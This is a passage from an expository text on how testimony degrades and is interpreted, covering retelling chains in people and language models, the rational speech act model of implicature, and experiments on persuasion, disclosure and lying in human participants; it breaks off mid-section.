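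Suppose everyone in the library chain starts with a prior of 0.3 that it is open, and states her own belief correctly 90% of the time. Someone who hears "open" then comes to believe it with probability 0.79, and someone who hears "shut" comes to believe the library is open with probability 0.05. The person five places after the first believes it is open with probability 0.35 if the first person believes so, and 0.28 if the first person believes it is shut. Both figures are close to the prior of 0.3, so the message at the end mostly reflects what people in the chain already expected.

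This result depends on learners choosing at random from their posteriors. If everyone instead adopts the more probable answer, people in this example believe whatever they hear, and the chain drifts towards half and half. With a prior of 0.05, nobody would believe "open" even after hearing it. Griffiths and Kalish found that, for learners who adopt the most probable answer, the outcome depends on how much information passes between them as well as on their priors. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had people learn mathematical functions from one another in chains, and confirmed the drift towards the learners' own biases.

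Ordinary conversation shows a similar pull. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015), the first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. That person then discussed it with a second, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all three distorted. Two pieces that people had added along the way also reached the end.

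The messages in different chains also diverged. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first message was missing from another's, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%. Participants in one chain ended up talking about breast-feeding, and those in another about Greenpeace protests. Negative statements survived better than positive ones, and people who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to pass on a more alarming message. That correlation was only 0.25, and Moussaïd and colleagues measured opinions after the conversations, so it is weak evidence that opinions shaped the retelling. The messages had a clearer effect on listeners, whose views moved about 45% of the way towards the tone of what they heard.

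In simulations based on these results, groups of like-minded people eventually returned to their original view, or moved to a more extreme version of it, even when the first message had contradicted their original view.

### Retelling by language models

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran much longer chains with language models in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had small models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news story was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. When the other language was Thai, the story by the tenth round was that a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By the hundredth, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock caused an explosion.

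When Llama 3.1 8B translated news articles, factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Making the sampling less random and the prompts stricter reduced the loss. The models were weak by current standards, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about newer ones.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a more recent model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and a task closer to gossip. Each copy of the model received a text from the last and had to share "the important parts" with the next. One text was an invented news story about a city renovating its libraries, with 26 details to track. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted best, while hedges, quotations and attributions tended to disappear. The instruction to share the important parts encourages some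 of this loss, since a good summary also drops details.

For testimony, the missing attributions matter most. In the original story, a councilman who had voted against the project said that its budget was likely to grow. If a retelling keeps the prediction but omits the councilman, the reader can't take his opposition into account. Texts that began with different degrees of certainty also converged on the same moderate confidence, so readers can learn little about the strength of the original evidence from the tone of the final version. People who read the retold texts remembered fewer facts than people who read the originals, but they rated the texts as more credible.

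## The rational speech act model and what the speaker knows

When language models retold a story, they tended to drop hedges, among other details. This loses information, because a word such as "probably" is evidence of how much the speaker knows. Her other word choices are evidence too. If she says that some of the apples are red, you can ask why she didn't say that all of them are.

The rational speech act (RSA) model turns that question into a calculation.

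### Why "some" suggests "not all"

Suppose there are three apples, and before anyone speaks you think it equally likely that none, one, two or three of them are red. The speaker has seen all three and can say that "none", "some" or "all" of them are red. Logically, "some" is true even if all three are red, but most people who hear it conclude that at least one isn't. Linguists call this a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale from weaker to stronger, and a speaker who uses the weaker word suggests that the stronger one doesn't apply.

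The model starts with a literal listener, who takes words at face value. On hearing an utterance u, he rules out every state of the world w in which u is false, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

L₀(w given u) = P(w) / P(u is true) if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise

After "some", he gives one, two and three red apples a probability of 1/3 each.

The speaker wants this listener to end up believing the truth, and she prefers not to waste effort. Her utility for saying u when the state is w is:

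U(u, w) = log L₀(w given u) − cost(u)

The cost might reflect the length of the sentence or how hard it is to think of. She doesn't always choose the best utterance, but the better one is, the more often she chooses it:

S(u given w) = exp(α × U(u, w)) / (sum of exp(α × U(u′, w)) over every utterance u′)

The number α measures how strictly she maximizes her utility. If α is 1 and words cost nothing, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so she chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would assign to the true state after hearing it. When all three apples are red, that probability is 1 for "all" and 1/3 for "some", so she says "all" three times in four and "some" otherwise. She never says anything false, because a false sentence has a utility of minus infinity, so when one or two apples are red she always says "some", the only true option.

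A pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to this model of the speaker:

L₁(w given u) = P(w) × S(u given w) / (sum of P(w′) × S(u given w′) over every state w′)

| Red apples | Literal listener after "some" | Chance that the speaker says "some" | Pragmatic listener after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/9 |

"Some" therefore raises the literal listener's probability that all three are red from 1/4 to 1/3, but lowers the pragmatic listener's to 1/9. The same result follows from treating the utterance like any other report. The speaker says "some" a quarter of the time when all three are red and two-thirds of the time when they aren't all red. The likelihood ratio for "all three are red" is therefore 3/8, which lowers the odds from 1 to 3 to 1 to 8.

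In this model an implicature comes in degrees, whereas on the traditional account it either arises or it doesn't. Degen (2023) points out in a review of the field, *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, that the implicature should be stronger when there are more objects. With N apples and the same assumptions, the probability that all are red is 1/N for the literal listener and 1/N² for the pragmatic one, so a pragmatic listener who hears that some of ten apples are red gives only a 1% chance that all ten are. "Some" is a poorer description of ten red apples than of three, so a helpful speaker would be more reluctant to use it. Degen knew of no detailed test of this prediction.

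The question the speaker is answering matters too. If you asked her whether any of the apples were red, "some" and "all" would answer you equally well, and a truthful speaker would use them equally often when all three were red. The probability that all three were red, given that she said "some", would then be 1/5.

Other utility functions model speakers who persuade, flatter or exaggerate. We can model a speaker who is merely uninformed by keeping the same utility function and averaging it over her beliefs about the world.

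### A speaker who has seen only some of the apples

Let k stand for what the speaker has observed. Her expected utility is then:

U(u, k) = sum over w of P(w given k) × log L₀(w given u) − cost(u)

If a sentence is false in any state the speaker still considers possible, its expected utility is minus infinity, so she says only what she is certain of. This is a strict version of Grice's maxim against speaking without adequate evidence.

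Suppose she has looked at one apple, picked at random, and it is red. She now gives one, two and three red apples probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. She can't risk "all", so she says "some". If the apple she sees is green, she can't be sure of any of the three sentences, so let's assume that she then says nothing. If you know how many apples she has looked at but not what she saw, "some" should leave you with these probabilities:

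| Apples she has seen | One red | Two red | Three red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

A speaker who has seen every apple would probably have said "all" if all were red, so the fact that she didn't is evidence that not all of them are. A speaker who has seen only one apple would never have said "all", so you learn nothing from the fact that she didn't. You learn only that the apple she saw was red, which makes it more likely than before that all three apples are red.

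Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, tested this prediction online with 50 people. In one of their stories, Laura receives three letters of a kind that almost always contain cheques. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with cheques inside, from none to three. Laura then said on the phone how many letters she had looked at and that some of the letters had cheques inside. Participants divided another $100 the same way. Goodman and Stuhlmüller made cheques common on purpose, because if they were rare, people would bet little on all three letters having cheques, whatever Laura said.

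Participants also bet on whether Laura knew the exact number, and some of them thought she might know more than she had said. They put an average of $27 on her knowing when she had looked at one letter, and $35 when she had looked at two. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's main analysis keeps only trials where the participant bet at least $70 on the expected answer, which removes about 40% of the trials in which Laura had seen only some of the letters. In the remaining trials, people bet much less on three letters than on two if Laura had looked at all the letters. If she had looked at only one or two, the bets did not differ significantly, so the implicature had disappeared.

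A second experiment, with another 50 people, used numbers instead of "some". When Laura said that one letter had a cheque, people took her to mean exactly one if she had looked at all three letters, but not if she had looked at only one. If she said "one" after looking at two letters, the total could not be three, because she would have said "two" if both had contained cheques. But the letter she hadn't opened might still contain a cheque. In line with this, people bet little on three and did not favour one over two.

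Goodman and Stuhlmüller take this to support the controversial view that "one" literally means "at least one", and that listeners infer "exactly one". A simpler explanation may be that participants took Laura to be talking only about the letters she had looked at, in which case a literal meaning of "exactly one" would produce the same pattern of bets.

The results are a problem for theories in which grammar turns "some" into "some but not all" automatically, whatever the speaker knows. Goodman and Stuhlmüller allow that such theories could add a rule for ignorant speakers, but think they would have to add much more to explain the results with number words.

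The model they compared with the data differed slightly from the one they described. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, noticed that the plotted predictions come from a simpler calculation, in which the speaker imagines one state at random from her beliefs and looks for a good description of it. Such a speaker sometimes asserts things that, for all she knows, could be false. In the apple example, after seeing one red apple, she would say "all" 60% of the time. The implicature disappears with either speaker, so the main conclusion holds, but the random-state speaker would be an unreliable witness.

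### From words to knowledge

Listeners often don't know how much the speaker has seen, but they can use her words to infer it. Suppose you think it equally likely that she has looked at one apple or at all three. If she says "all", she must have looked at all three. If she says nothing, she must have looked at just one, and it was green. If she says "some", the probability that she has looked at all three rises only from 0.5 to 0.53. The probability that all three are red is then 0.29, which lies between the 0.11 you would reach if you knew she had looked at all three and the 0.50 you would reach if you knew she had looked at one.

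Scontras and colleagues point out that many earlier accounts of implicature assumed the speaker was well informed unless something suggested otherwise. In an RSA model, her competence is another latent variable, much like the reliability of a witness in Bovens and Hartmann's model. But an RSA speaker who knows little chooses weaker words, whereas Bovens and Hartmann's uninformed witness guesses and sounds as sure as anyone else.

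Words for probability make this easier to study because people use them to describe their own uncertainty. Herbstritt and Franke (2018), in *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty*, borrow an example about Liem, a man who likes green shirts. His father has seen him in green on 500 of 800 days, and a friend has seen him in green on five of eight. The proportion is the same, but the friend has more higher-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what the probability is. Only the father knows enough to say that Liem is "definitely likely" to be wearing green, and the friend should say that it "might be probable".

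In Herbstritt and Franke's experiments, an urn held ten balls, some red and some blue, and a sender drew a few of them, looked at them and put them back. Whether she draws four balls and three are red, or draws eight and six are red, her best guess is that eight of the ten are red. But if every mix was equally likely beforehand, after the smaller sample she can be only 82% sure that most of the balls are red. After the larger sample she is certain, because she has seen six red balls.

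Eighty-nine people played the sender and completed the sentence "The next ball will … be red" with a word or phrase from a list. After six red balls out of eight, they reliably chose "probably". After three out of four, they split almost equally between "probably" and "possibly". A statistical model that used both the number of red balls and the size of the sample predicted their choices better than one that used only their average estimate of how many balls were red, so they weren't simply converting a single probability into a word.

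Another 145 people played the receiver. They read the sentence and guessed what was in the urn, how many balls the sender had drawn and how many of those were red. "Certainly" and "certainly not" led to opposite guesses about the colours but similar guesses about the number of balls drawn, and the same was true of "probably" and "probably not". People seem to have used the strength of the expression to judge how much the sender had seen, and its direction to judge what she had seen. Because the experimenters asked for these guesses, the result is better evidence that listeners can make this inference than that they usually do.

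### What silence is worth

A listener can treat silence as one of the speaker's options. Suppose the probability that the library is open on a holiday is 0.3, and that your neighbour mentions it half the time when she has seen it open and never when she has seen it shut. If she has just walked past and doesn't mention it, her silence has a likelihood ratio of one half, and the probability that the library is open falls to about 0.18. Her silence is weaker evidence if she may not have seen the library. If there was only a 60% chance that she had walked past, the ratio would be 0.7 and the probability would fall to 0.23.

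Scontras and colleagues suggest including a silent option in an RSA model whenever a speaker might reasonably prefer not to speak. Suppose the speaker who has seen all three apples can also say nothing, at no cost. Silence leaves the literal listener's prior of 1/4 for each state unchanged. But if she stays silent, the pragmatic listener's probability that one or two apples are red rises from 0.5 to 0.71. She would probably have said "none" or "all" if either had been true, because each identifies the exact number of red apples.

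Whether a model includes silence as an option also affects what her words mean. If she can stay silent, the probability that all three apples are red after she says "some" is 0.16 instead of 0.11. The modeller has to decide which options to include, and the right choice is rarely obvious.

### Fit to data and room to adjust

RSA models usually fit average judgments well. In an early test that Scontras and colleagues describe, people saw a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and bet on which one a speaker meant by "blue". The model gives the square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". According to Goodman and Frank, the predictions correlated strongly with people's average bets. For Laura's letters, the correlation was 0.96.

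That number is less impressive than it sounds, because Goodman and Stuhlmüller chose two parameters to fit the data and some of the bets were easy to predict, such as those placed after Laura had looked at all three letters and said "three". When they kept every trial and used each participant's own expectations, the correlation with average bets was still 0.95, but the median for individual participants was 0.75.

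An average can also hide differences between people. If the average probability that all three apples are red is 1/9 after "some", everyone could be reasoning like the pragmatic listener, or a third of people might take "some" literally and assign 1/3 while the rest are certain that it means "not all". Goodman and Frank say that participants in most experiments were at chance when a puzzle required further layers of reasoning about what the other person was thinking. In one experiment that was more complex, about 15% of people showed signs of deeper reasoning of this kind.

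The parameter α is hard to interpret. Scontras and colleagues say that most published models use values between 0 and 20, and that outside evidence rarely favours a particular value. Yet the choice greatly affects the predictions. With α at 1, "some" leaves a probability of 0.11 that all three apples are red, and with α at 3.4, the value that Goodman and Stuhlmüller fitted, it leaves about 0.01. Raising α to 2 gives a probability of exactly 1/21. Keeping α at 1 gives the same result if the speaker imagines a pragmatic listener instead of a literal one, and a second pragmatic listener interprets her. No amount of data from this task could therefore distinguish a higher α from this extra level of reasoning.

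Modellers can also choose which alternative utterances to include. If the speaker could also say "some but not all", and the model doesn't penalize longer utterances, the probability of three red apples after plain "some" rises from 0.11 to 0.24, because a speaker who had seen one or two red apples would now often use the longer phrase. This illustrates what linguists call the symmetry problem, which is to explain why "some" excludes "all" but not "some but not all", when the speaker could have said either. Traditional accounts count "all", but not the longer phrase, as an alternative to "some". RSA modellers can include both and penalize the longer one for the extra effort it takes. If this penalty makes "some but not all" a quarter as attractive to the speaker, the probability falls to 0.15.

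Degen sees this flexibility as an advantage, since researchers can use RSA to find out which alternatives people seem to have in mind. She reports that people find "some" a less natural description of a small set when number words are available, which makes sense if they compare it with "two" or "three". Goodman and Frank describe a similar explanation of why children struggle with implicatures. In one experiment, most five-year-olds accepted that "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three had. But three-year-olds can draw implicatures in games where the alternatives are objects in front of them, so the older children may have trouble thinking of "all" rather than trouble with the reasoning.

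Both explanations are plausible, but a model that can take almost any list of alternatives is hard to refute unless researchers fix the list before they see the data. Tests are more convincing when they check predictions that the model makes whatever its parameters. One such prediction is the effect of Laura's knowledge, which the model got right. It has done less well on the effect of prior beliefs.

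### Prior beliefs in the wrong places

If Bayes' rule governs interpretation, a listener's expectations should affect it, and sometimes they do. *Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals* (Carcassi, 2022) used an RSA model to predict what number people would have in mind after hearing "more than n". With a prior that leaves a reasonable chance of very large numbers, the model reproduced several features of existing data.

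In other cases, people's expectations have less effect than the basic model predicts. Suppose you were already 90% sure that all three apples were red, and thought the other possibilities were equally likely. In the model, hearing "some" lowers that 90% to 77% if the literal listener treats the states as equally likely, and only to 87% if he shares your expectations, so you would still think that all three were probably red. But when Degen and two colleagues told people in 2015 that someone had thrown 15 marbles into a pool and that "some of the marbles sank", people concluded that some had floated.

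Their explanation is the "wonky worlds" model, in which the listener also considers whether his usual expectations apply. In the apple example, you would hear "some" 56% of the time if the four states were equally likely, but only 29% of the time if all three apples were red nine times in ten. Hearing "some" is therefore evidence that the situation is unusual, which is a reason to rely less on what you expected. Degen reports that the model tracked people's beliefs about the marbles and about how strange the situation was.

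A listener in one of the witness models would respond to the same surprise by trusting the speaker less. He might think that Kevin, who reported on the marbles, hadn't looked properly. The wonky worlds model assumes that the speaker is informed and truthful, so its listener can explain the surprise only by supposing that the world is unusual. A fuller model would have the listener weigh both explanations.

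*Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022) identifies a more serious problem. If you ask which of Mary and Peter came to a party, and the answer is "Mary did", you infer that Peter didn't. Linguists call this an exhaustive reading. The basic RSA model explains it by the effort of speaking. "Mary but not Peter" takes more effort to say than "Mary and Peter", so speakers have more reason to shorten it to "Mary".

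But if the two nearly always go out together, "Mary came" works well as a short way of saying that both did, because a literal listener will assume that Peter was there, and it works badly as a way of saying that she came alone. Let α be 1, and let effort make "Mary and Peter" half as attractive as it would otherwise be and "Mary but not Peter" a quarter as attractive. If Peter accompanies Mary half the time, "Mary came" lowers the probability that he came from 0.5 to 0.43. If he accompanies her 90% of the time, it raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.95. Cremers and colleagues call this an anti-exhaustive reading. It seems wrong, because nobody who knew that both had come would answer the question with "Mary did".

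They tested it with a story in which Alex is buying a sandwich and may add soup, which a lunch deal makes cheap or free. Participants first estimated how likely she was to buy soup if she bought the sandwich. One group then learned what she had bought and typed what she would say if someone asked. Another group read her answer and estimated again how likely she was to have bought soup.

When Alex had bought both the sandwich and the soup, none of the 72 people had her say just "the sandwich", however predictable the soup was. When she had bought only the sandwich, people were slightly more likely to make that explicit if soup had seemed likely, as RSA predicts. Of the 147 people who read the answer "the sandwich", 15 raised their estimate of how likely she was to have bought soup. Most of them had started with low estimates, whereas the model predicts such anti-exhaustive readings when soup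 is expected. Cremers and colleagues conclude that these responses were probably mistakes.

The listeners' inferences also didn't match the speakers' choices. Since nobody used "the sandwich" to mean both items, a listener who knew how these speakers behaved would have put the chance of soup near zero. Participants put it well above zero, and higher if they had expected soup beforehand. This may be partly because asking about soup suggested that it was still possible. Taken at face value, though, their answers show that they were not reasoning backward from the speakers' actual choices.

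Cremers and colleagues fitted nine versions of RSA to the data, and the basic one came last. The wonky worlds model tied for first place, but its best fit required an 86% chance that normal expectations didn't apply, which is high for an everyday story about a sandwich. It also treated "the sandwich and the soup" as taking no more effort to say than "the sandwich". When Cremers and colleagues assumed that the two longer answers took equal effort, as their similar lengths suggest, the wonky worlds model fell towards the bottom of the ranking. The models that still did well gave the sentence a second possible meaning, as if it contained a silent "only". This supports the theory that grammar explains some of what RSA had attributed to reasoning.

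The evidence is mixed. In an earlier study, Wilcox and Spector (2019) reported anti-exhaustive readings, though Cremers and colleagues describe those results as too noisy for firm conclusions. In a Stanford thesis, *The Role of Prior Belief and the QUD in Exhaustivity Inference*, listeners used their expectations much as an RSA model predicted. Cremers and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which exhaustive readings hardly changed with either people's expectations or the number of alternatives. This counts against the prediction that implicatures strengthen as the number of objects grows.

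Defenders of RSA have a good answer to the point about grammar. Degen describes work by Michael Franke and Leon Bergen in which grammar generates the possible readings of a sentence and RSA chooses among them. Combining the two explained people's judgments of complex sentences better than grammar or RSA alone. So the lunch experiment is evidence against deriving every implicature from informativeness and cost, but not against the idea that listeners reason about speakers.

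The mismatch between speakers and listeners is a harder objection to answer. It is consistent with RSA, since the theory describes only what listeners assume about speakers. But that means researchers can't check a listener's assumptions by watching what speakers do.

### Beyond a handful of sentences

Degen's review lists further limits. Most RSA models cover only a few states and sentences that the researcher lists in advance. Exact Bayesian inference becomes impractical as those lists grow, so people must be using some approximation, and the theory doesn't yet specify which. The models also usually process only complete sentences, whereas people start interpreting after the first few words. Researchers have begun to extend RSA by using neural language models to supply possible utterances and their likely interpretations, with some success for image descriptions and spatial directions.

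The list of alternatives is probably the hardest part of the model to scale up to testimony. In the three-apple example, you know everything the speaker could have said, but a witness describing a robbery could have chosen any of thousands of sentences. How much you should infer from "I saw a man near the shop" depends on whether she considered saying "I saw the defendant."

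## Speakers who want to persuade or deceive

A prosecutor in a robbery trial picks his evidence to win. If his whole case is one witness who saw a man near the shop, the jurors may wonder why he didn't call anybody who saw the robbery. They could end up thinking the defendant is less likely to be guilty than they did before the prosecutor spoke. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain it by adding a persuasive term to the utility of an RSA speaker. Let w be the true state and g the state she wants the listener to believe in. Leaving out the cost of speaking, her utility for an utterance u is:

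U(u, w) = log L₀(w given u) + β × log L₀(g given u)

The first term is the informative speaker's utility from the previous section. The second rewards her for moving a literal listener towards g, and β is the weight on this reward. A false sentence still has a utility of minus infinity, so this speaker chooses only among true sentences.

Suppose a greengrocer wants you to think that all three of her apples are red, with α and β both set to 1. If they are all red, she says "some" only 10% of the time, compared with 25% for a speaker who just wants to inform you. After she says "some", the probability that all three are red is 1/21, compared with 1/9 if the informative speaker had said it. Even 1/9 is below the prior of 1/4, so "some" lowers the probability even without a persuasive motive, because an informative speaker would also have preferred "all" if every apple were red. To isolate the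 effect of persuasion, an experimenter needs a task in which every option is equally informative.

### The stick game

Barnett and colleagues designed a task in which two contestants try to persuade a judge. The judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks is above or below 5 inches. Each stick is from 1 to 9 inches long, with every length equally likely. One contestant earns money if the judge decides the average is above 5, and the other if he decides it is below. Both contestants can see all the sticks, and each shows the judge one.

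Suppose the contestant arguing for "above" shows a 6. If she picked it at random, the other four have an expected average of 5, and the expected average of all five is (6 + 20)/5 = 5.2. But if she showed her longest stick, none of the others is longer than 6, and the expected average of all five is only about 3.8. The table gives the probability that the average is above 5, which starts at 0.47 because some sets average exactly 5.

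| Length of the stick shown | If she picked it at random | If it is her longest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

If a contestant always shows her longest stick, even an 8 does not support her claim that the average is above 5. But if her opponent, who is paid to argue for "below", showed a 6 as his shortest stick, the average would have to be above 5. The hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's interest relies on similar reasoning.

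In the experiment, 723 people first saw an example set of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and said which stick each contestant would show. They then played the judge and marked their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. Of the participants, 67% had expected the contestants to show their strongest stick. When people in this group saw a stick only an inch past the midpoint, their average belief in the contestant's case was 34.7, compared with 50.1 among those who had expected a weaker stick. An earlier run with 708 people found the same pattern.

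People sorted themselves into these groups by their answers, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the difference, since both groups did about equally well on stricter checks. A more serious limitation is that everyone played the contestants before judging, which may have prompted them to think about motives when they judged. Barnett and colleagues say they don't claim people reason this way spontaneously.

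The main rival explanation uses "anchor-and-adjust" models, which leave out the speaker. In these models, a listener compares each piece of evidence with a reference point and moves their belief up or down by the difference. If the reference point is neutral, favourable evidence can never lower belief, and this version fitted the data badly. If the reference point is a minimum strength that listeners demand, favourable evidence weaker than that lowers belief. This version fitted exactly as well as a persuasive RSA model that ignored participants' expectations of the speaker.

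The RSA model outperformed the rival model only when Barnett and colleagues let it treat the groups differently, and then by about 3 points on a measure with a standard error of 9. They didn't give the rival model the same information, though they accept that it could use expectations about the speaker to set its reference point. The link between people's expectations and their judgments is therefore better evidence for the theory than the model comparison is.

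The fitted speaker also tries only weakly to persuade. With the best-fitting β of 2.26, she would show the 9 from the example set only about 36% of the time. The fit also lowers every predicted judgment by 11 points to allow for how people use a slider, which accounts for some of the drop below 50.

### Faint praise

A reference letter can backfire in the same way. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) trace the damage to what the letter omits. If a referee doesn't mention the maths of an applicant called James, the omission is evidence, like the neighbour's silence about the library. It lowers the probability that James is good at maths whenever the referee would be more likely to omit the subject if James were bad at it. Suppose you start with a probability of 0.6 that he is good. His maths teacher would praise his maths 80% of the time if he were good, and would say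 he was bad at it 10% of the time if he were bad. If her letter doesn't mention maths, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, and the probability that he is good falls to 0.25. A tutor who barely knows James might mention his maths only 10% of the time if he were good and never if he were bad. The same omission from the tutor would lower the probability only to 0.57.

Harris and colleagues tested the effect of weak praise on 95 students, who rated whether James should get a university place in mathematics. Some then read that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". Ratings fell when this remark came from the maths teacher who had taught him throughout his course, but didn't change reliably when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. The same remark raised ratings when the teacher had already praised his mathematical ability. This result counts against theories in which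 people average each new piece of information with what they already think, since averaging in a weak compliment should pull down a high opinion.

The contrast between teacher and tutor was less clear and was significant only on a one-tailed test. Participants also estimated how likely the referee was to leave out James's ability at maths if he was good at it and if he wasn't. Of the 62 people who had read only the weak praise and gave these estimates, 58 thought the omission more likely if he wasn't. Those 58 must include most of the people who read the tutor's letter, whose ratings didn't reliably fall, perhaps because they thought the difference in likelihood was small.

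### Claims that can be checked and claims that can't

Economists have studied similar problems since the early 1980s, usually by asking what happens when speaker and listener each respond as well as possible to the other. Paul Milgrom's 1981 result concerns speakers who can withhold facts but can't fake them. For example, hygiene inspectors might give restaurants ratings from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each owner could display the certificate or hide it.

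If no owner displayed a certificate, diners would expect an average rating of 3, so owners with a 4 or 5 would gain by displaying theirs. The remaining restaurants would then average 2, which gives owners with a 3 a reason to display theirs too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so owners with a 2 also display theirs. Diners can then infer that any restaurant without a certificate on display has a rating of 1. Economists call this process unravelling. Because diners are sceptical of restaurants that display nothing, they learn every rating, even though owners want to reveal only good news.

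Unravelling requires diners to know that the owner has a rating. If inspectors have visited only half the restaurants, a bare window implies an average of about 2.6, so owners with a 1 or a 2 can hide among those who have nothing to display. James's tutor benefits from the same uncertainty, because you can't tell whether he is hiding something or doesn't know.

It also requires diners to be sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were too trusting of silence. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and their predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld. They had good reason to withhold, since an owner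 with a 2 does better by leaving the window bare if diners take that to mean a 3.

When nobody can check a claim and making it has no direct consequences for the speaker, her interests limit how much she can communicate. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out this limit in 1982. Suppose a repair needs some share of your savings, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The builder knows the share and always wants you to set aside 0.1 more. If you believed her exact figures, she would add 0.1 to them. If you subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would add 0.2, so you can't trust any exact figure she gives.

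She can still be honest about rough categories. Suppose she says "small job" when the share is below 0.3 and "big job" when it is above, and you respond by setting aside 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. When the true share is exactly 0.3, she wants you to set aside 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. Below 0.3 she prefers your response to "small job", and above it your response to "big job", so she never gains by misreporting the category. With a smaller bias, she could use more categories. If she wanted you to set aside 0.25 too much or more, her words could tell you nothing. (These figures assume that both of you mind an error in proportion to its square.)

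The stick game resembles Milgrom's problem because a contestant can't invent a stick. The persuasive RSA speaker is also limited to true statements, so a model of outright lying needs another constraint on what the speaker says.

### Designing and catching lies

In *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022), the risk of being caught restrains the sender from lying. She weighs what a lie would gain her against the chance that the receiver will challenge it. The receiver weighs the chance that she is lying against what a false accusation would lose him. Each therefore needs a model of the other, and when their interests conflict, this reasoning can continue without settling. Oey and colleagues avoid this by having each player assume that the opponent reasons only a limited number of steps, and average over that number.

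They tested the model with a game. A sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. In one version, if the receiver accepts the report, the sender gets a point for each red marble reported and the receiver gets a point for each blue one. If the receiver catches the sender lying, the sender loses 5 points and the receiver gains 5. If the receiver makes a false accusation, the receiver loses 5 points and the sender still gets her points.

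Players tried to win by as large a margin as possible. With these payoffs, a receiver should challenge a report of k red marbles if the probability that it is false is above 5/(5 + 2k). This threshold is about 26% for a report of seven and 56% for a report of two. The receiver should therefore challenge large reports more often, even when they are no less plausible, because accepting them reduces the receiver's margin more.

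In the first experiment, 212 students each played 100 rounds against a computer that they believed was another person. They lied more often when they had drawn few marbles of the color they were rewarded for. They also adjusted their lies to the mix of marbles in the box, which both players could see. When senders rewarded for red drew five red marbles and reported a different number, their reports averaged 4.8 if 20% of the box was red, 5.5 if 50% was, and 6.3 if 80% was. A sender whose only concern about lying was her self-image, or who thought receivers made accusations at random, would have had no reason to make this adjustment. The 4.8 average is odd because it is below the true count of five. Some of these reports may have been mistakes, which Oey and colleagues counted as lies.

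Receivers took the sender's motives into account. With an evenly mixed box, the report they were most likely to accept was 3.6 red marbles if the sender profited from red, and 6.6 if she profited from blue. In a second experiment, the receiver could see only part of the box, and senders tailored their lies to the receiver's beliefs, even when the senders knew those beliefs were wrong.

These results contrast with the usual finding, which Oey and colleagues cite, that people detect lies only about 54% of the time. Much of that research concerns facial expressions, pauses and other superficial signs, which are poor evidence of lying. In the marble game, receivers judged the claim by its content, its prior probability and the sender's incentives.

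### Misleading without lying

A speaker can often persuade without lying. For example, a contestant whose sticks are 9, 2, 2, 1 and 1 can show the 9 and leave a trusting judge with the wrong answer. Oey and colleagues summarize work by Keith Ransom and colleagues, and by Michael Franke and colleagues, which found that senders generally prefer misleading to outright lying, but choose to be uninformative when receivers are suspicious. This fits the models, in which a misleading truth works only on a listener who doesn't allow for how the speaker selected it.

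Speakers can also persuade or mislead by stretching vague words. Barnett and colleagues point to a similar model by Vignero (2022), which explains how speakers do this with words such as "possibly" and "probably". Suppose an adviser's honest probability that an investment will pay off is equally often 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A neutral adviser says "probably" from 0.7 upwards and "possibly" otherwise, so the average probability is 0.8 when she says "probably" and 0.3 when she says "possibly". An adviser who earns a commission might also say "probably" at 0.5. The average for "probably" then falls to 0.7, and the average for "possibly" falls to 0.2, because she now says it only when the investment looks bad. A client who knows about the commission can adjust how he interprets both words, but he can no longer tell an even chance from a good one.

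### When the speaker's goal is unknown

The contestants' incentives were public, but outside the laboratory listeners usually have to guess. An RSA listener can treat β as one more latent variable and infer it together with the truth:

P(w, β given u) is proportional to P(w) × P(β) × S(u given w, β)

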